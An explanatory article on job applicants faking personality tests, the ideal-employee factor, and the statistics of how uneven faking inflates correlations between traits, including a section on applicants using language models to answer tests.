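# Applicant faking and the ideal-employee factor in personality tests

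## What is the ideal-employee factor?

The ideal-employee factor is a pattern that psychologists have found in the personality tests of some job applicants. When people with nothing to gain take such a test, how tidy they claim to be is only weakly related to how kind they claim to be. But in some groups of applicants, those who describe themselves as unusually well organised also tend to describe themselves as unusually considerate, active and self-reliant. Schmit and Ryan (1993) first reported this in *The Big-5 in Personnel-Selection*, which compared students' and job applicants' answers to the same short questionnaire. The questionnaire's five traits accounted well for the students' answers but not for the applicants', which showed signs of a further dimension that mixed desirable statements from several traits. Schmit and Ryan called it the ideal-employee factor because the applicants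 seemed to be describing an ideal employee.

Personality tests had only just come back into favour for hiring. In 1965, the psychologists Guion and Gottier reviewed twelve years of research and concluded that one could hardly recommend the tests for employment decisions. Their view prevailed for more than 25 years, until two statistical reviews of the evidence led psychologists to reconsider it in 1991 (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007, *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts*). Much of the new research relied on a five-trait model of personality, but nobody had established whether it held for job applicants.

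An applicant has to work out the answer to an arithmetic question, but can often tell which answer an employer wants to a personality question. Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998), in *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*, give as examples "I am a productive person" and "I don't like to waste time". An employer has almost no way to check the reply. Advice on how to exploit this goes back at least to William Whyte's *The Organization Man* (1956), which has an appendix on cheating on personality tests.

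### Items, traits and factors

A personality questionnaire consists of short statements, called items. The test-taker rates each item, typically from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the score for a trait is the sum of the ratings on its items. Schmit and Ryan used the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, which the psychologists Paul Costa and Robert McCrae published in 1989. It has 60 items, while the full-length version has 240, as Fahey notes in a thesis on the longer test.

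The inventory measures the Big Five, the most widely used set of broad personality traits. They are conscientiousness (being orderly, careful and hard-working), agreeableness (being warm and cooperative), extraversion (being sociable and energetic), openness to experience (being curious and imaginative) and emotional stability, which many tests score in reverse as neuroticism. A newer model, HEXACO, has six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Its agreeableness and emotionality differ somewhat from the Big Five's agreeableness and neuroticism. The main addition is honesty-humility, which appeals to employers because it helps to predict misconduct at work, according to Anglim, Morse and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Job Applicants to Non-applicants Using an Item-level Bifactor Model*.

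Research on applicants relies mainly on two statistics. The standardised difference, d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 puts the average applicant above about 69 percent of the comparison group. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two scores rise and fall together across people. Either statistic can change without the other. If every applicant added exactly one point to every answer, all the averages would go up but no correlation would change.

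Factor analysis is used to find a small number of unseen dimensions, or factors, that could have produced the correlations among all the items. An item's loading measures how strongly it reflects a factor. In the simplest case, the correlation that a factor produces between two items is the product of their loadings.

An invented test has four items, two about conscientiousness ("I keep things in order", "I finish what I start") and two about agreeableness ("I am courteous", "I think of other people's feelings"). If each item loads 0.7 on its own trait and the two traits are unrelated, items about the same trait correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and items about different traits do not correlate. Two factors, one for each trait, therefore reproduce all the correlations.

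Now suppose that among applicants, all four items also load 0.5 on a third factor, uncorrelated with both traits. This adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to every correlation. Items from the same trait now correlate at 0.74, and order and courtesy, previously uncorrelated, correlate at 0.25. A model in which each item loads only on its own trait and the traits are uncorrelated cannot produce that 0.25 with any loadings.

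A researcher can account for this overlap by letting the two traits correlate or by adding the third factor. With four items as regular as these, both methods work perfectly. In a real questionnaire, with a dozen items to a trait, the extra loadings may be uneven, so that some items of a trait share a lot with desirable items from other traits while others share very little. An added factor can capture these differences between items of the same trait, but a correlation between whole traits cannot.

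### What Schmit and Ryan found

Schmit and Ryan used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which factor. A program then finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. The smaller the remaining gap, the better the model fits. The five-factor model fitted the student data but not the applicant data.

*Responding to personality tests in a selection context* (Kelhe, Kleinmann and colleagues, 2012) describes the extra dimension more fully. The items that loaded on it came from different traits. Together they described someone conscientious, productive and hard-working who was also likable, courteous, thoughtful, considerate, organised, active and self-reliant. This description is close to what a hiring manager might write in a job advertisement.

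Kelhe and colleagues stress that, among applicants, the items still loaded on the Big Five traits they belong to, and that some also loaded on the sixth factor. An applicant's answer about keeping order therefore still carried information about orderliness, mixed with something else. The loadings on the sixth factor also varied from item to item. The researchers take this as evidence against the explanation that answers correlate merely because the same person gave them all on the same form, which should affect every item about equally.

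A poor fit alone does not prove that a sixth factor exists, since a five-factor model can fail for other reasons. For example, many personality items reflect a second trait besides the one they are meant to measure; Fahey cites research in which most items did. But the model fitted the students' answers to the same items, so this overlap cannot fully explain the poor fit. The main evidence for a sixth factor is the difference in fit between the groups.

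The contrast has its own weakness because the groups contained different people. Students and job applicants are likely to differ in age and work experience, as well as in what they stand to gain from a test. Schmit and Ryan were right to write only that their data suggested an ideal-employee factor.

Two years later, Schmit, Ryan and colleagues took up part of this problem in *Frame-of-Reference Effects on Personality Scale Scores and Criterion-Related Validity* (1995). They varied the instructions for the same inventory, asking people to answer either in the ordinary way or as applicants. They also varied the items, some of which mentioned work and some of which mentioned no setting. People answered more positively when they answered as applicants and when the items mentioned work. Part of the experiment compared people with themselves, which showed that the situation can change how the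 same person answers. This result concerns how positive the answers were, whereas the 1993 finding concerned how they correlated with one another.

Schmit and Ryan attributed the factor to what test-takers think they have been asked to do. In anonymous research, people answer roughly as they would describe themselves to a stranger. They compare each statement with their picture of themselves, and because that picture mixes strengths and weaknesses (tidy but shy, kind but nervous), the separate traits show up in the data. Applicants also have in mind the person the employer hopes to find. If they answer partly as that person would, their answers to quite different questions have a common source.

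### Faking and other flattering answers

It is tempting to conclude that the applicants were lying. Some probably were, but the factor alone cannot show it.

Socially desirable responding is the broad term for describing oneself too favourably. Seitz, Spengler and Meiser (2025), in *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, follow a long tradition in dividing it into self-deception, which is directed at oneself, and impression management, which is directed at others. Impression management is deliberate and is usually called faking. They also distinguish both from habits such as ticking the ends of the scale whatever the question. Such habits stay with a person from one test to the next, whereas socially desirable responding depends on the occasion, because what counts as a good answer depends on who is asking.

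Self-deception is harder to treat as an error to remove from the scores. Rosse and colleagues note that people who score high on measures of it also report high self-esteem and little depression, so a rosy view of oneself may be part of one's personality. Perinelli (2026) describes two types of this unconscious bias, an egoistic one in which people see themselves as exceptionally competent or courageous, and a moralistic one in which they see themselves as exceptionally honest or kind. Either could make favourable answers on several traits correlate without any wish to mislead an employer. Students also deceive themselves, so if self-deception produces the applicants' extra factor, the prospect of a job must make self-deception stronger or more uniform.

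The psychologist Robert Dipboye, one of five former journal editors whose panel discussion Morgeson and colleagues wrote up, counts an answer as faked only if it meets three conditions. The test-taker must know themselves well enough to answer accurately, understand the item as its author meant it, and knowingly answer untruthfully to create an impression. Many inaccurate answers fail at least one of these conditions. When Dipboye's own students took the tests used in hiring, they kept asking what "often" and "things" meant. A person who agrees with "I am a leader" without ever having led anyone may sincerely believe that they could. Dipboye suspected that outright lying was a small part of the trouble with personality tests, but he offered this as a hypothesis from his reading and experience and had no measurements to support it.

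Applicants can also answer differently from research participants without flattering themselves. Someone who is untidy at home but meticulous at the office can honestly give an employer and a researcher different answers about tidiness, because they think of the office when an employer asks and of their whole life when a researcher does. *Personnel selection and the five-factor model* (Smith, Hanges and Dickson, 2001) accordingly treats socially desirable responding and Schmit and Ryan's point about frames of reference as separate criticisms of using the Big Five with applicants.

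Klehe and colleagues leave open whether applicants fake deliberately. Applicants may decide to present themselves as the ideal candidate, or they may imagine themselves succeeding in the job and then recall episodes that fit that image. Both processes produce similar answers, so researchers can't distinguish them by factor analysis alone. They need more evidence, such as a second test of the same people when nothing is at stake.

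### A factor with several names

Cellar, Miller and colleagues (1996) found something similar in *Comparison of factor structures and criterion-related validity coefficients for two measures*. They gave 423 flight attendant trainees two Big Five tests, one a questionnaire and the other a list of paired opposite adjectives. Six factors fitted the responses better than five on both tests, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one test's wording. However, they conceded that "it is still not clear what the sixth factor is".

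Later names for the factor imply different things about applicants. Pauls and Crost wrote of a "faking factor", which implies that applicants meant to mislead. Biderman and Nguyen preferred "faking ability", which also implies that some people are better at it than others. "Ideal-applicant self-presentation", which Kelhe and colleagues trace to the panel of editors, describes the answers without implying a motive. The original name has the same advantage, and Kelhe and colleagues kept it.

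Anglim and colleagues use a broader term, the evaluative factor, for a dimension on which items load roughly in proportion to how good the answer looks. It can appear in any testing situation, including anonymous research. An ideal-employee factor might be a stronger form of this dimension, or it might follow the demands of a particular job, where being very talkative, for example, could count against a candidate. The first studies did not establish which. Researchers also disagreed about whether applicants' answers had an unusual structure at all. Michael Campion, another of the editors, surveyed the literature up to May 2002 and found four studies of whether faking alters a test's factor structure, two of which had found an effect.

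### The dispute over a general factor of personality

Schmit and Ryan's finding also matters outside hiring, in the debate over what the general factor of personality is. The Big Five are not fully independent even when nothing is at stake. Anglim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average correlation between them, ignoring sign, was 0.23. The desirable ends tend to go together, so people who call themselves conscientious are also somewhat more likely to call themselves agreeable and calm. The general factor is a single dimension extracted from these correlations. Some psychologists regard it as a real trait that sits above the five, while others see little more than a shared tendency to give the answer that looks good. When Bäckström and colleagues rewrote personality items in more neutral language, the average loading on the general factor fell from 0.56 to 0.09, which supports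 the second view. In support of the first, some studies have found that the factor in people's self-descriptions correlates with the factor in descriptions by others who know them, although the size of the correlation depends heavily on the statistical model.

An ideal-employee factor would look much like a general factor of personality, since in both, the desirable answers to questions about different traits load together. If the prospect of a job can produce such a factor, then finding one is not enough to show that people have a corresponding trait. That would take further evidence, for example that the factor predicts how people behave. But even if incentives can create a general factor, they may not have created the one found in anonymous research, where there is no job at stake. Incentives also do not always change the factor much. *The Motivation and Opportunity for Socially Desirable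 Responding* (2019), which compares 3,980 people who took a test either for selection or for their own development, reports higher scores under selection but nearly the same general factor.

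## How much do applicants change their answers, and on which traits?

Faking can produce an ideal-employee factor only if applicants change their answers about several traits. By 1998, as Rosse and colleagues noted, experiments had shown that people could raise their scores by nearly half a standard deviation when a researcher asked them to. It was less clear whether applicants did so without being asked.

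### Volunteers who try to look good

Viswesvaran and Ones (1999) pooled the results of the experiments in a meta-analysis. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) lists those results by trait. In experiments that compared volunteers who answered honestly with others who tried to make a good impression, the second group scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on agreeableness and 0.60 to 0.65 higher on the other four traits. They raised all five scores by similar amounts, perhaps because an instruction to look good gives little reason to favour one trait over another.

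In other experiments, the same people took the test twice, once honestly and once faking. The gains were less even across traits, at 0.93 for emotional stability and 0.89 for conscientiousness but only 0.47 for agreeableness. The samples were small (259 people for openness, 921 for emotional stability), so the differences between traits are uncertain.

### Applicants compared with other people

*A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies comparing job applicants with non-applicants, such as current employees. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. The average applicant therefore scored higher than about 67 percent of non-applicants on conscientiousness, but higher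 than only about 54 percent on extraversion. For agreeableness, Martínez and Salgado give the difference as 0.16.

The ranking of traits by how much applicants changed their answers also differed substantially for some jobs, including sales. Birkeland and colleagues took this as a sign that applicants distort their answers on the traits they think the job requires. Pauls and Crost (2005) found that the pattern depends on the job in experiments too.

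A later review by Salgado (2016), with more than 31,000 people for each trait, gives yet another order of traits. Applicants stood out most on openness.

| Trait | Volunteers faking, separate groups | Volunteers faking, same people twice | Applicants, Birkeland and colleagues | Applicants, Salgado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
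| Openness | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Agreeableness | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

In both reviews, real applicants raise their scores less than volunteers who are trying to fake, and raise their extraversion and agreeableness scores very little. The reviews' findings on openness differ, which the mix of jobs may explain.

Like Schmit and Ryan's study, both reviews have the weakness of comparing applicants with non-applicants who are different people. Current employees have already passed some kind of selection. If they are more conscientious than the average applicant, the comparison underestimates how much applicants inflate their scores.

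### The same applicants tested twice

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the same people once as applicants and once when little is at stake. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) analysed 20 such studies. People scored moderately higher when they were applying, and their scores were slightly less spread out. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) gives the effects as about 0.59 for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion. Birkeland and colleagues' figure for extraversion was only a quarter as large, which may be partly due to who was in the groups.

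Hu and Connelly found a larger difference when people took the test first as applicants and later with nothing at stake. People's rankings also shifted more in these studies. Faking may not fully explain these results. An employer who retests only the people it hired is retesting people whose first scores were high partly by chance, so their scores would fall a little even if nobody had faked. When the honest test comes first, people may remember their answers and feel bound to repeat them when they apply, which would make the difference look too small.

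Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025), in *Testing personality in student selection*, used the honest-first order with 448 people who had applied to train as teachers in Austria. The applicants filled in a short Big Five questionnaire in a voluntary online study and then answered the same items in the admission exam. Average scores rose on all five traits, most of all on emotional stability (d = 0.92). Openness, conscientiousness and extraversion rose by about 0.3 and agreeableness by 0.19. These values are the average change in each trait divided by the spread of the individual changes. The more usual method, dividing by the spread of the scores themselves, lowers the figure for emotional stability to about 0.77, which is still well above the other traits.

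Emotional stability may have risen the most partly because applicants had more room to raise it. On a scale that ends at 5, they started at 3.48 for emotional stability and 4.30 for conscientiousness. But this can't be the full explanation, because they also used a larger share of the available room on emotional stability: about a third, compared with a fifth on conscientiousness and an eighth on agreeableness.

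Weissenbacher and colleagues also asked the applicants how important each trait was for a teacher. Those who rated a trait as more important did not raise their own score on it more than the others did. This is some evidence against the idea that applicants tailor their answers to the job, but it may only mean that the applicants largely agreed about what a teacher should be like.

Applicants raise their scores on all five traits, but by different amounts, so the evidence does not support the idea that they inflate every desirable answer equally. This is weaker evidence against an ideal-employee factor, because average changes don't show whether the people who raised one trait most also raised the others. The small changes in agreeableness are still surprising, since Schmit and Ryan's ideal employee was courteous and considerate as well as hard-working. Perhaps applicants improve their answers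 to the few items about courtesy and consideration but not to the rest of the agreeableness scale.

### How many applicants fake?

Estimates of the share of applicants who fake run from a few percent to more than 60 percent. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, cite figures of around 14 percent from the 1960s and of 30 and 62 percent from more recent work, and they worry that faking is becoming normal. But the recent studies used quite different methods, so the figures can't establish a trend.

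The figure of about 30 percent comes from a survey by Donovan, Dwight and Hurtz (2003). To encourage honest replies, they used a technique that uses chance to disguise each person's answer. In one version, everyone rolls a die in private. Those who roll a one must say "yes", those who roll a six must say "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession, but the researcher can work out the overall rate. If 36 percent say "yes", about 17 percent did so because they rolled a one. The other 19 percent came from the two-thirds who answered truthfully, so about 29 percent of people have faked.

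Survey results depend heavily on what counts as faking. According to *Faking Personality Assessment*, a white paper from the test publisher Hogrefe, Griffith and Converse (2011) found that 32 percent of respondents admitted exaggerating their good traits on questionnaires, but only 15 percent admitted giving completely false answers. Tett and Simonet describe two other kinds of faking that people might not admit to. Some applicants pick whatever they think the organisation wants without considering whether it is true of them. Others describe the reputation they intend to earn in the job.

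Other researchers look for faking in the scores. Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, tested applicants and retested them later. Tett and Simonet, who take the figure of 62 percent from this work, report that some applicants who were hired with high conscientiousness scores scored lower six months later. An employer using the later scores would have hired a substantially different group. Donovan, Dwight and Schneider (2014), in *The Impact of Applicant Faking on Selection Measures*, also tested the same people twice and found similar results.

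Counting fakers this way requires deciding how large a drop must be to count as faking. A low threshold misclassifies honest people as fakers because of ordinary measurement error, while a high one misses mild exaggeration. Griffith and Converse later estimated that 30 to 50 percent of applicants had misrepresented themselves at some point, well below 62 percent.

The lowest estimate comes from Hogan Assessments, a company that sells personality tests. Its *Can Job Applicants Fake Personality Tests?* describes a study of 5,000 rejected applicants who retook a test after six months. Although they had a reason to change their answers, only 5 percent had significantly different scores, and only about half of those had improved. However, they were applying for a job both times. If they had already presented themselves as well as they could the first time, their scores would have stayed the same,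 however much they had faked. The psychologists who ran the study seem to have recognized this, since they concluded that people are "all faking all the time" and that faking therefore doesn't matter.

Tett and Simonet add that two later studies found sizable score increases when applicants retook a test. They also cite a suggestion that Hogan's applicants had put their effort into other tests, such as cognitive ability tests, because the personality scores carried little weight in the decision.

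If 40 percent of applicants faked and the rest answered as they would in anonymous research, the fakers would have to raise their conscientiousness scores by about 1.1 standard deviations to produce the estimated average rise of 0.45. Volunteers who are trying to look good raise their scores by less than that. It seems more likely that a larger number of applicants improve their answers slightly, and that the surveys and retests mainly detect those who change their answers more.

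### Making people choose

A forced-choice test makes exaggeration harder by asking people to choose between statements. ITB Academic Tests gives the example of "I am a highly reliable team player" and "I am an effective problem-solver", which both sound good. In theory, people who see no advantage in either answer will pick the true one.

Cao and Drasgow's *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), a meta-analysis of such tests, found that scores rose by only 0.06 overall when the stakes were high. The tests limited faking best when their statements were equally desirable. Scores rose more on traits that were highly relevant to the job, so applicants still seem to have worked out some of what the employer wanted.

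Martínez and Salgado doubt the figure of 0.06. Much of the data came from one study of more than 120,000 people, in which the supposedly honest group took the personality test alongside other tests used for real selection. Nobody told them that the personality test was only for research. If they believed that it counted, both groups had a reason to fake, and a small difference between them would not show that the test resists faking.

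In their meta-analysis, Martínez and Salgado excluded studies whose honest group may not have answered honestly. They found that applicants scored 0.35 higher on conscientiousness, with differences of −0.21 to 0.05 on the other four traits. They conclude that forced-choice tests are robust against faking. But a few very large samples dominate their figures as well. For agreeableness, 5 of the 11 applicant samples contain nearly all of the 88,851 people.

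The result for conscientiousness is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a forced-choice test barely reduces the inflation. On ordinary rating scales, applicants score 0.37 higher on this trait, by Martínez and Salgado's own average of the two earlier reviews. Forced choice does remove most of the inflation in emotional stability, but employers have most reason to want an accurate score for conscientiousness because it best predicts performance across jobs.

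How the test is scored helps to explain the pattern. In an ipsative test, people rank all the statements in each group, so an applicant who raises their score on conscientiousness has to lower it on another trait. In experiments with ipsative tests, people who answered honestly and then faked their answers raised their conscientiousness by 1.08 standard deviations and their extraversion by 0.87, while their agreeableness fell by 0.49. Only 366 people took part, and the results for agreeableness varied a great deal between studies. Still, these volunteers evidently saw that some good qualities would impress an employer more than others, so statements that are equally flattering in general may not be equally useful for getting a job.

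Quasi-ipsative tests loosen this link, so raising the score on one trait need not lower the score on another. In similar experiments with these tests, conscientiousness scores rose by only 0.41. Direct comparisons with rating scales have given mixed results. In one that Martínez and Salgado cite, faking raised scores by 0.26 on a forced-choice test and 0.96 on a rating scale, but another found that it affected both formats about equally. The meta-analysis by Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, suggests that people can still fake forced-choice tests, but generally to a lesser extent than rating scales.

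Applicants cannot raise all their scores at once on an ipsative test, so the lack of a general rise on such a test is weak evidence about how they want to present themselves.

### Warning people not to fake

Employers can also warn applicants that they may detect faking or that it will have consequences. *Comparing the Efficacy of Faking Warning Types in Preemployment Personality Tests* (Moon, Daljeet and colleagues, 2025) pooled 34 studies and found that warnings reduced faking by 0.31 standard deviations on average. The most effective warnings targeted people's ability, opportunity and motivation to fake at the same time and reduced it by 0.36.

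If this held for real applicants, a warning would remove most of the 0.45 by which they inflate their conscientiousness scores. But warnings had the least effect in recruitment settings and on people who were not university students. The results also varied so widely that Moon and colleagues expect every type of warning to fail in some contexts.

Warnings can also do harm. ITB Academic Tests points out that they may make honest but self-critical people anxious. A warning that all faking will be detected is also false, since no existing method can do that.

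### Letting a language model answer

Until recently, an applicant who wanted to fake well had to understand the job, guess what each question was for and choose a suitable answer. A language model can now do much of this if the applicant pastes in the job advertisement and the questions. Hogrefe cites two surveys from 2024 in which 29 and 38 percent of respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI in a recruitment assessment. The surveys asked about intentions, so the share who actually do it could be higher or lower.

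In two studies from 2024 that Hogrefe summarises, Phillips and Robie gave language models a job description and asked them for the ideal answers to a personality test. They compared these answers with those of people told to fake. The models' answers were more desirable and matched the job better. In several cases, the models outscored students on tests of conscientiousness. They did worse on integrity, and their answers fitted the job less closely when the researchers reset the model before each question so that it couldn't use the earlier ones. Forced-choice tests were harder for both people and models to fake.

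In a later experiment, however, uncoached ChatGPT did not consistently do better than people. Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, asked both to present themselves as favourably as possible for a particular job. AI systems have improved considerably since then, so the result is a poor guide to what an applicant can achieve with a current model.

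The experiment also included two established checks for faking. An impression management scale contains claims that are too good to be true, such as never having lied. In an overclaiming test, people say how familiar they are with various things, some of which don't exist. The researchers told some of the people, and ChatGPT, that the test contained such checks. Robie and colleagues found that this hardly changed the impression management scores of either. But ChatGPT then claimed to know fewer of the invented things, and Hogrefe reports that its overclaiming scores no longer differed meaningfully from those of the human fakers.

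Test publishers are therefore looking for evidence in how applicants behave during the test. Hogrefe's testing system records response times and whether the applicant switched to another window, as someone copying questions into a chatbot might. Neither proves that the applicant used AI, since people also pause or switch windows for innocent reasons. An AI agent that completes the whole test by itself may leave a different pattern, but Hogrefe says researchers have not yet investigated this.

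## How can faking make separate traits rise and fall together?

In the simplest case, faking raises the correlations between traits only if some applicants fake more than others. A little algebra shows why, and why the effect could be large in one group of applicants and too small to notice in another.

### What faking adds to a score

Psychologists traditionally treat a test score as a true score plus a random error. Ziegler and Buehner (2009), in *Modeling Socially Desirable Responding and Its Effects*, treat faking as a further error that is not random, because the same person would make it again in the same situation. As an equation, a person's score on trait i is

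Xᵢ = Tᵢ + bᵢF + eᵢ

Here T is the person's true level of the trait, F is how much the person fakes, and e is random error. Each person has a single value of F, which affects all their scores. The weight b is the same for everyone but can differ between traits, because most applicants have more reason to exaggerate their diligence than their love of art.

To see whether two scores rise and fall together, take each person's distance from the average on both, multiply the two distances, and average the products over everyone. This average is the covariance, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. For two traits, i and j, multiplying out the equation gives nine products. If faking is unrelated to the true traits, and the random errors are unrelated to anything, seven of the nine average out to zero. What remains is

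Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = Cov(Tᵢ, Tⱼ) + bᵢbⱼVar(F)

Var(F), the variance of F, measures how much people differ in their faking. Someone who fakes more than average scores too high on both traits, while someone who fakes less falls behind on both. If everyone fakes by the same amount, Var(F) is zero, so the average scores rise but the covariance between the traits doesn't change. Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* that such an equal shift would not harm comparisons between people, as long as the scale had no upper limit.

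Ziegler and Buehner note that true orderliness makes the answers to questions about orderliness correlate with each other, whereas faking raises the correlations among all the answers that people fake, whichever traits the questions measure.

### A worked example

In this example, five traits each have a variance of 1, and every pair has a true correlation of 0.20. That is about the average Biderman, McAbee and colleagues (2019) give for the Big Five in *Validity of evaluative factors from Big Five and HEXACO questionnaires*. In the example, b is 1 for every trait and there is no random error.

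If Var(F) is 0.25, every covariance rises from 0.20 to 0.45. Each score's variance also rises, from 1 to 1.25, because faking is a second reason for people's scores to differ. The correlation is therefore 0.45 / 1.25 = 0.36. If Var(F) is 1, the correlation is 1.20 / 2 = 0.60.

Researchers often summarise such a pattern by the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most total variance. When all five traits correlate with each other at r, its share of the variance is (1 + 4r) / 5. If the traits are unrelated, this share is 20 percent, the same as that of any one trait. The table shows what happens when some people add a fixed amount to all five scores and the rest answer honestly.

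| Who fakes, and by how much | Average rise | Var(F) | Correlation between traits | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 36% |
| 30 percent add 1 standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 47% |
| 50 percent add 1 standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 49% |
| 70 percent add 1 standard deviation | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 47% |
| Everyone adds 1 standard deviation | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 36% |
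| 50 percent add 2 standard deviations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 68% |

If a proportion p of people add an amount d to their scores and the rest add nothing, the variance of F is d² × p × (1 − p), which is largest when half the people fake. Groups with 30 and 70 percent fakers therefore have the same correlations between traits, though the average rise is more than twice as large in the second group. An average rise of one standard deviation can occur with correlations of 0.20 if everyone adds the same amount, or 0.60 if some people add more than others.

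The amount each faker adds to their scores matters more than the number of fakers, because the formula squares that amount. If 30 percent of people fake, the correlation rises to only 0.24 when they each add half a standard deviation, but to 0.57 when they each add two.

Birkeland and colleagues' estimate for conscientiousness, an average rise of 0.45 standard deviations, is therefore compatible with very different correlations between traits. If 45 percent of applicants add one standard deviation and the rest add nothing, the correlation is 0.36. If all applicants add about 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between people, the correlation is 0.23, which a researcher could easily mistake for no change. If most applicants improve their answers only slightly, faking may often raise scores without visibly changing how the traits correlate.

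### Why applicants differ

F probably varies somewhat from one applicant to another. In *Faking in personality assessment* (2011), Tett and Simonet describe faking as the product of opportunity, ability and motivation. Because the three multiply, an applicant who badly wants the job but can't tell what the employer is looking for will fake little, and so will one who can tell but doesn't care.

*Disentangling Substantive Traits and Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz, 2026) analyzed three sets of data from real selection, each with 1,824 to 3,046 people, using a statistical model that sorts people by their pattern of answers. About 40 percent of applicants seemed to answer from their own traits alone, about 50 percent from a mixture of their traits and what looked desirable, and about 10 percent from desirability alone.

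The last group is the least certain. Seitz also applied the model to answers that 1,070 volunteers gave under honest instructions and in an imagined job application. The share who answered from their traits alone fell from 79 to 40 percent when they imagined applying, as it should if the model detects faking. But the share who seemed to answer from desirability alone rose only from 2.4 to 3.1 percent. Some of these people may have an unusually flattering view of themselves, or may actually have the desirable traits.

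### Moving towards an ideal answer

The equation implies that if F is unrelated to the true traits, faking must make scores more spread out, as in the example, where the variance rose from 1 to 1.25. But real applicants' scores are usually less spread out than other people's. In Anglim and colleagues' data, applicants' standard deviations were about 20 percent smaller.

One cause is the ceiling of the rating scale. Suppose two people would honestly score 3.5 and 4.8 on a scale that ends at 5, and both try to add one point. They score 4.5 and 5, so the gap shrinks from 1.3 to 0.5. But Anglim and colleagues calculated that closeness to the ends of the scale explained only about a fifth to a quarter of the reduction. They think the main cause is that applicants with low honest scores raise them the most, while those already near the ideal have little to improve.

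Salgado (2016) bases a theory of faking on this narrowing: faking makes people's scores more alike, and the smaller spread reduces the covariances between scores. Covariances can shrink without correlations shrinking, so this theory need not contradict the idea that faking creates a common factor. If every standard deviation shrinks by 20 percent and every covariance by 36 percent, the correlations stay the same.

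Suppose the ideal lies two standard deviations above the average on each of the five traits. If all applicants moved a fifth of the way from their honest answers towards it, the average score would rise by 0.4, the standard deviation would fall by 20 percent and the correlation between traits would remain 0.20. If half the applicants moved two-fifths of the way and the rest did not move, the average would again rise by 0.4 and the standard deviation would fall by about 8 percent, but the correlation would rise to 0.35. A narrower spread therefore does not rule out an ideal-employee factor, which depends on whether applicants differ in how far they move.

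When Ziegler and Buehner asked psychology students to fake, the spread of most trait scores fell as the scores neared the top of the scale, yet some correlations between traits rose.

Even a few applicants who completely ignore their own traits when answering could greatly raise the correlation between traits. If a tenth of all applicants gave the ideal answer throughout and the rest were honest, the correlation in the example would rise from 0.20 to 0.43, although the average would rise by only 0.2. If Seitz's smallest group consists of such people, it could contribute to the factor well out of proportion to its size.

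Ceilings also change what share of people must fake for the effect to be greatest. In *The Effect of Faking on the Correlation Between Two Ordinal Variables* (2018), Bressan, Rosseel and Lombardi simulated honest answers to two items, then replaced the answers of a chosen share of people with more favourable ones. With five or seven answer options and no correlation between the honest answers, strong faking by 60 percent of people produced a correlation above 0.6. When 90 percent faked, the correlation was below 0.45, because most answers were near the top of the scale.

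With only two answer options, the correlation kept rising up to 90 percent fakers, the largest share they simulated. For example, half of honest people might answer yes to each of two unrelated yes-or-no questions, while fakers always answer yes to both. If 90 percent of applicants fake, much of the variation in answers is between the fakers and the few honest people, who often answer no. The correlation is then 0.47, compared with 0.33 when half of the applicants fake. The peak at one half in the earlier table therefore depends on fakers adding a fixed amount to their scores, which a short rating scale may not let them do.

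### Who fakes most

The derivation also assumed that faking is unrelated to the true traits. If that is wrong, two of the products that averaged out to zero come back:

Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = Cov(Tᵢ, Tⱼ) + bᵢbⱼVar(F) + bᵢCov(F, Tⱼ) + bⱼCov(F, Tᵢ)

If people with low true scores fake more, the last two terms are negative and reduce the inflation. In the example with Var(F) at 0.25, a correlation of −0.25 between faking and each trait cancels the inflation, leaving the traits correlated at 0.20. If people with desirable traits fake more, with a correlation of +0.30, the traits correlate at 0.48 instead of 0.36.

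The evidence is mixed on whether faking is positively or negatively related to the traits themselves. Anglim and colleagues' explanation of the narrower spread implies a negative relationship, but Seitz and colleagues cite several studies in which faking was associated with higher scores on the Big Five, even when other people had rated the traits. The two findings may concern different things. A measure of how desirable someone's answers are gives a high score to a person who changed nothing but was already close to the ideal, whereas F in the equation is only what the person added.

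### Traits that matter for some jobs

Faking inflates the correlation between two traits only if people fake both. If the weight b is 1 for conscientiousness and 0 for openness, the correlation between them falls slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18, because faking adds variation to only one of the scores. If a job calls for quiet, patient people, applicants may play down their extraversion. Its weight is then negative, and faking lowers its correlation with conscientiousness.

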